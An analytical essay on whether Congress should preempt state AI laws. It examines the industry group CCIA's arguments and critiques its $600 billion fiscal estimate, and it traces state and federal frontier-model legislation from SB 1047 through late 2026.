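When Congress preempts a state law, federal law displaces it. Suppose Congress requires the developer of a frontier model to hire an independent auditor every two years, and one state requires an audit every year. If the federal statute doesn't mention state law, the developer must obey both rules, which it can do by having a yearly audit. A court would set the state rule aside only if it conflicted with the federal one, for example because no company could comply with both. If Congress preempts all state audit rules, the developer has to be audited only every two years.

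Under floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum. The state may keep its yearly audit, but the federal law would override a state law that required an audit only every five years. This helps a national company less than full preemption does. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state would in effect decide how often it pays for an audit.

### The case against a patchwork

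CCIA's AI policy starts from the cost of complying with differing laws. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also worried that states would define AI products differently. He argued that small businesses would suffer most and that some services might leave states where compliance was too difficult. Jordan Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, though this figure measures concern rather than actual costs.

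State laws on frontier models conflict much less than this suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to publish a safety plan and to assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ mainly in the details. New York requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and California usually within 15 days, though both shorten this to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent evaluation. A developer could satisfy all three states by meeting New York's deadlines and paying for the evaluation Illinois requires.

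The California and New York laws also apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so they impose no direct costs on small businesses. CCIA's complaint is stronger against laws on chatbots or age checks, which can cover far more companies.

The CSIS finding does not prove that states will keep passing modest laws if Congress leaves them alone. Lobbying helped to produce the modest laws in California and New York, where legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluations amid industry opposition, and Illinois later kept that requirement.

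CCIA also argues that compliance costs slow the spread of AI. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, gave three reasons in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Vendors spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. Each state becomes a smaller market, which discourages investment. The risk of a lawsuit in one state can keep a whole category of tools out of that state, or out of the country if insurers refuse to cover the risk.

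Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 had become law. Such counts depend on what qualifies as an AI law. A review by the Transparency Coalition, which favours regulation, found just over 70 new laws that year, according to CFO Dive.

So far the slowdown is hard to see. In March 2026 CCIA (2026) called generative AI the most rapidly adopted general-purpose technology in modern history, with three in five American adults using it within three years. The association also commissioned a study of competition from the consultancy RBB Economics. Jones (2026) reported in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* that 28 firms launched more than 90 models in 2025, the year states passed those laws. Adoption might have been even faster without them, and Wagener's warning is mainly about laws to come. But by CCIA's own evidence, the market is growing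 quickly under state regulation.

CCIA concludes that Congress should set one rule, scaled to risk. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers told the panel. He said that what mattered was whether the country had a harmonised approach.

Consumer groups also want a national rule, but they object to losing stronger state ones. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and a federal floor. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

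Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Few states would then have reason to go further, which would answer much of the complaint about differing laws, but many companies would face a stricter law than they do now. The argument against a patchwork of state laws therefore doesn't settle how strict a single federal law should be. CCIA's European office has also called for delaying parts of the EU AI Act, which is already a single law for the whole union, so the association's objections to AI regulation go beyond inconsistency.

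A single rule is also risky because, if Congress gets it wrong, no state can correct the mistake or try something else. On the panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, made this point about a proposal to block state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

### The $600 billion estimate

On 28 November 2025, Wagener estimated that preempting the patchwork of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Some $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

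The contract figure is based on the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend over a decade on professional services, such as consultants and lawyers. Workers who use AI told CCIA that it made them 15 percent more productive on average. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption at these firms by 20 percent, and multiplies the two percentages to get a 3 percent gain in productivity. Wagener also assumes that competition would make the firms pass all of that gain on to the government as lower prices.

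He gives no source for the 20 percent, and the multiplication works only if that figure means another 20 workers in every 100 start using AI. By CCIA's count, about 40 percent of American adults already use generative AI at work. If the share is similar among contractors' staff, a 20 percent increase adds 8 workers in every 100, making the productivity gain 1.2 percent and the saving $15.6 billion.

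The tax figure matters much more. Wagener started with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year alone. He assumed the gain would build evenly over the decade, applied the average federal tax take of 17.3 percent of GDP, and added up the revenue for the ten years.

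His sums are correct, but Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, and Wagener attributes all of it to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP through 2035 without preemption. It also contradicts his own contract calculation, in which preemption raises adoption by only 20 percent.

The table below shows how much the results depend on this step. The second row halves the adoption effect in both parts of Wagener's estimate. The last two rows use the Penn Wharton forecast as the baseline without preemption and assume that each additional percent of adoption raises the tax gain by one percent.

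| Assumption | Contract savings | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagener's estimate | 15% × 20% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion | 100% × $561 billion = $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Adoption effect halved | 15% × 10% × $1.3 trillion = $19.5 billion | 50% × $561 billion = $280.5 billion | $300 billion |
| Preemption raises adoption by 20% in both parts | $39 billion | 20% × $561 billion = $112 billion | $151 billion |
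| Preemption raises adoption by 10% in both parts | $19.5 billion | 10% × $561 billion = $56 billion | $76 billion |

Even the halved estimate of $300 billion is generous, because it assumes that half of AI's entire contribution to GDP depends on preemption. The third row applies Wagener's own adoption figure consistently, which gives a quarter of his total.

Other estimates based on the same forecast are lower. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Penn Wharton thought AI as a whole could cut deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, but warned that it was too early to project the effect on the budget. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, put the reduction in debt at about $435 billion by 2035. Wagener thus attributes a larger fiscal benefit to preemption than these researchers attribute to AI. The estimates differ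 partly because Penn Wharton expects the strongest boost in the early 2030s, while Wagener spreads it evenly. Deficits also depend on spending and interest, not just taxes.

Gaudette and Moller add that the Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 forecast already included faster productivity growth from AI. Congress had not preempted state laws by then.

Wagener calls his estimate conservative because it uses the lowest forecast of AI's effect on output, Penn Wharton's. The others he lists range from $2.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI could raise output by far more than Penn Wharton expected, but a larger forecast does not show what share of the gain depends on preemption.

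An earlier version shows how much the estimate depends on its inputs. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules*, published in May 2025, Wagener put the savings at up to $269 billion: $65 billion from an assumed 25 percent productivity gain for contractors, and $204 billion in tax revenue. For the tax figure, he used a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, worth about $120 billion, and counted $120 billion in each of ten years. But extra growth accumulates, so the gain should be about $240 billion in the second year and about $1.2 trillion in the tenth. With this correction, the May forecast would produce more than $1.1 trillion in revenue, twice the November figure.

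### From SB 1047 to the executive order

California's legislature passed the first major state bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, placed duties on developers, the operators of their computing clusters, and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Industry strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

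In 2025 the industry tried to stop state AI laws altogether. Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on them into a large budget bill. The first Senate version, from Ted Cruz, covered all state and local AI laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). Cruz later tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Wagener's May estimate was an argument for the House proposal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The proposal did not fit well with CCIA's stated aim of a harmonised national approach, because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

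Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter successor to SB 1047, in September. CCIA had joined a coalition seeking what CCIA (2025) called a "more balanced, risk-based approach". After the signing, the association cautioned in its *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025) that the law's scope and compliance burdens might slow AI development.

CCIA opposed New York's RAISE Act more strongly, testifying against it and asking for a veto. It said the bill would make developers liable for outcomes outside their control and restrict open research. Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, warned against laws that "assign responsibility to the wrong actor". This is close to the argument for Section 230, that the person who does the harm should be held responsible rather than the company whose service he used. The comparison is weaker for AI because the developer's model, rather than a user,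 produces the answers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, when its text no longer included mandatory outside evaluations or protection for whistleblowers.

President Trump had called on Congress to put a single federal AI standard into the annual defence bill. Wagener published his $600 billion estimate ten days later to support this. Congressional leaders declined, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws.

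The order could not repeal any state law. Pat Garofalo, quoted in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), called it an attempt to "intimidate and blackmail states". Butler also argued that the president lacked the power to ban state regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But states may change their laws even if they have not lost in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

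### Setbacks in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would preempt state AI laws and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers said the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to consult industry experts and tailor its rules. He added that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". This warning was credible because CCIA was already suing several states over their internet laws. He did not mention catastrophic risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

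Butler called the same framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) objected that the framework's exceptions for consumer and child protection laws did not mention the states' new privacy and AI laws.

CCIA did not always side with the administration. It had signed a letter defending Anthropic that month, and it also joined an amicus brief in the company's case against the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

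In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing on 4 March. After the bill passed, Kyle Sepe, CCIA's state policy manager, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it on 7 May, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A bipartisan House proposal then came closer to what CCIA wanted. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, meaning that Congress would turn these state rules into national ones. CSIS also favours this approach.

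They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covered only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on them for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws, so even this version would have left in place much of what CCIA complains about, including state rules on chatbots for children. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

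In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that switches to floor preemption. By early December there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

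CCIA continued to make the same case when it published its 2026 survey of state AI laws on 30 November. The survey found that nearly every state with an active session had introduced an AI bill. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, quoted Stokes, who said a consistent national approach was "essential to protecting consumers" and to America's lead in AI. The announcement singled out the Illinois audit law as an example of what states were doing.

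### Audits and the floor

Schruers appeared on the panel with Butler and Fiefia the next day. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This division would give CCIA a national rule for frontier models but not for most of the products its members sell.

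On audits, Schruers said lawmakers must first define what an auditor would measure and against what standard. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He had a point, because without an agreed standard an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan but has little basis for judging whether the plan is any good. His point does not settle whether the law should require audits at all. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were still considering that question and looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

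Schruers said the goal should be a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. A federal floor would meet that goal only if it were strict enough that states saw no need to exceed it.
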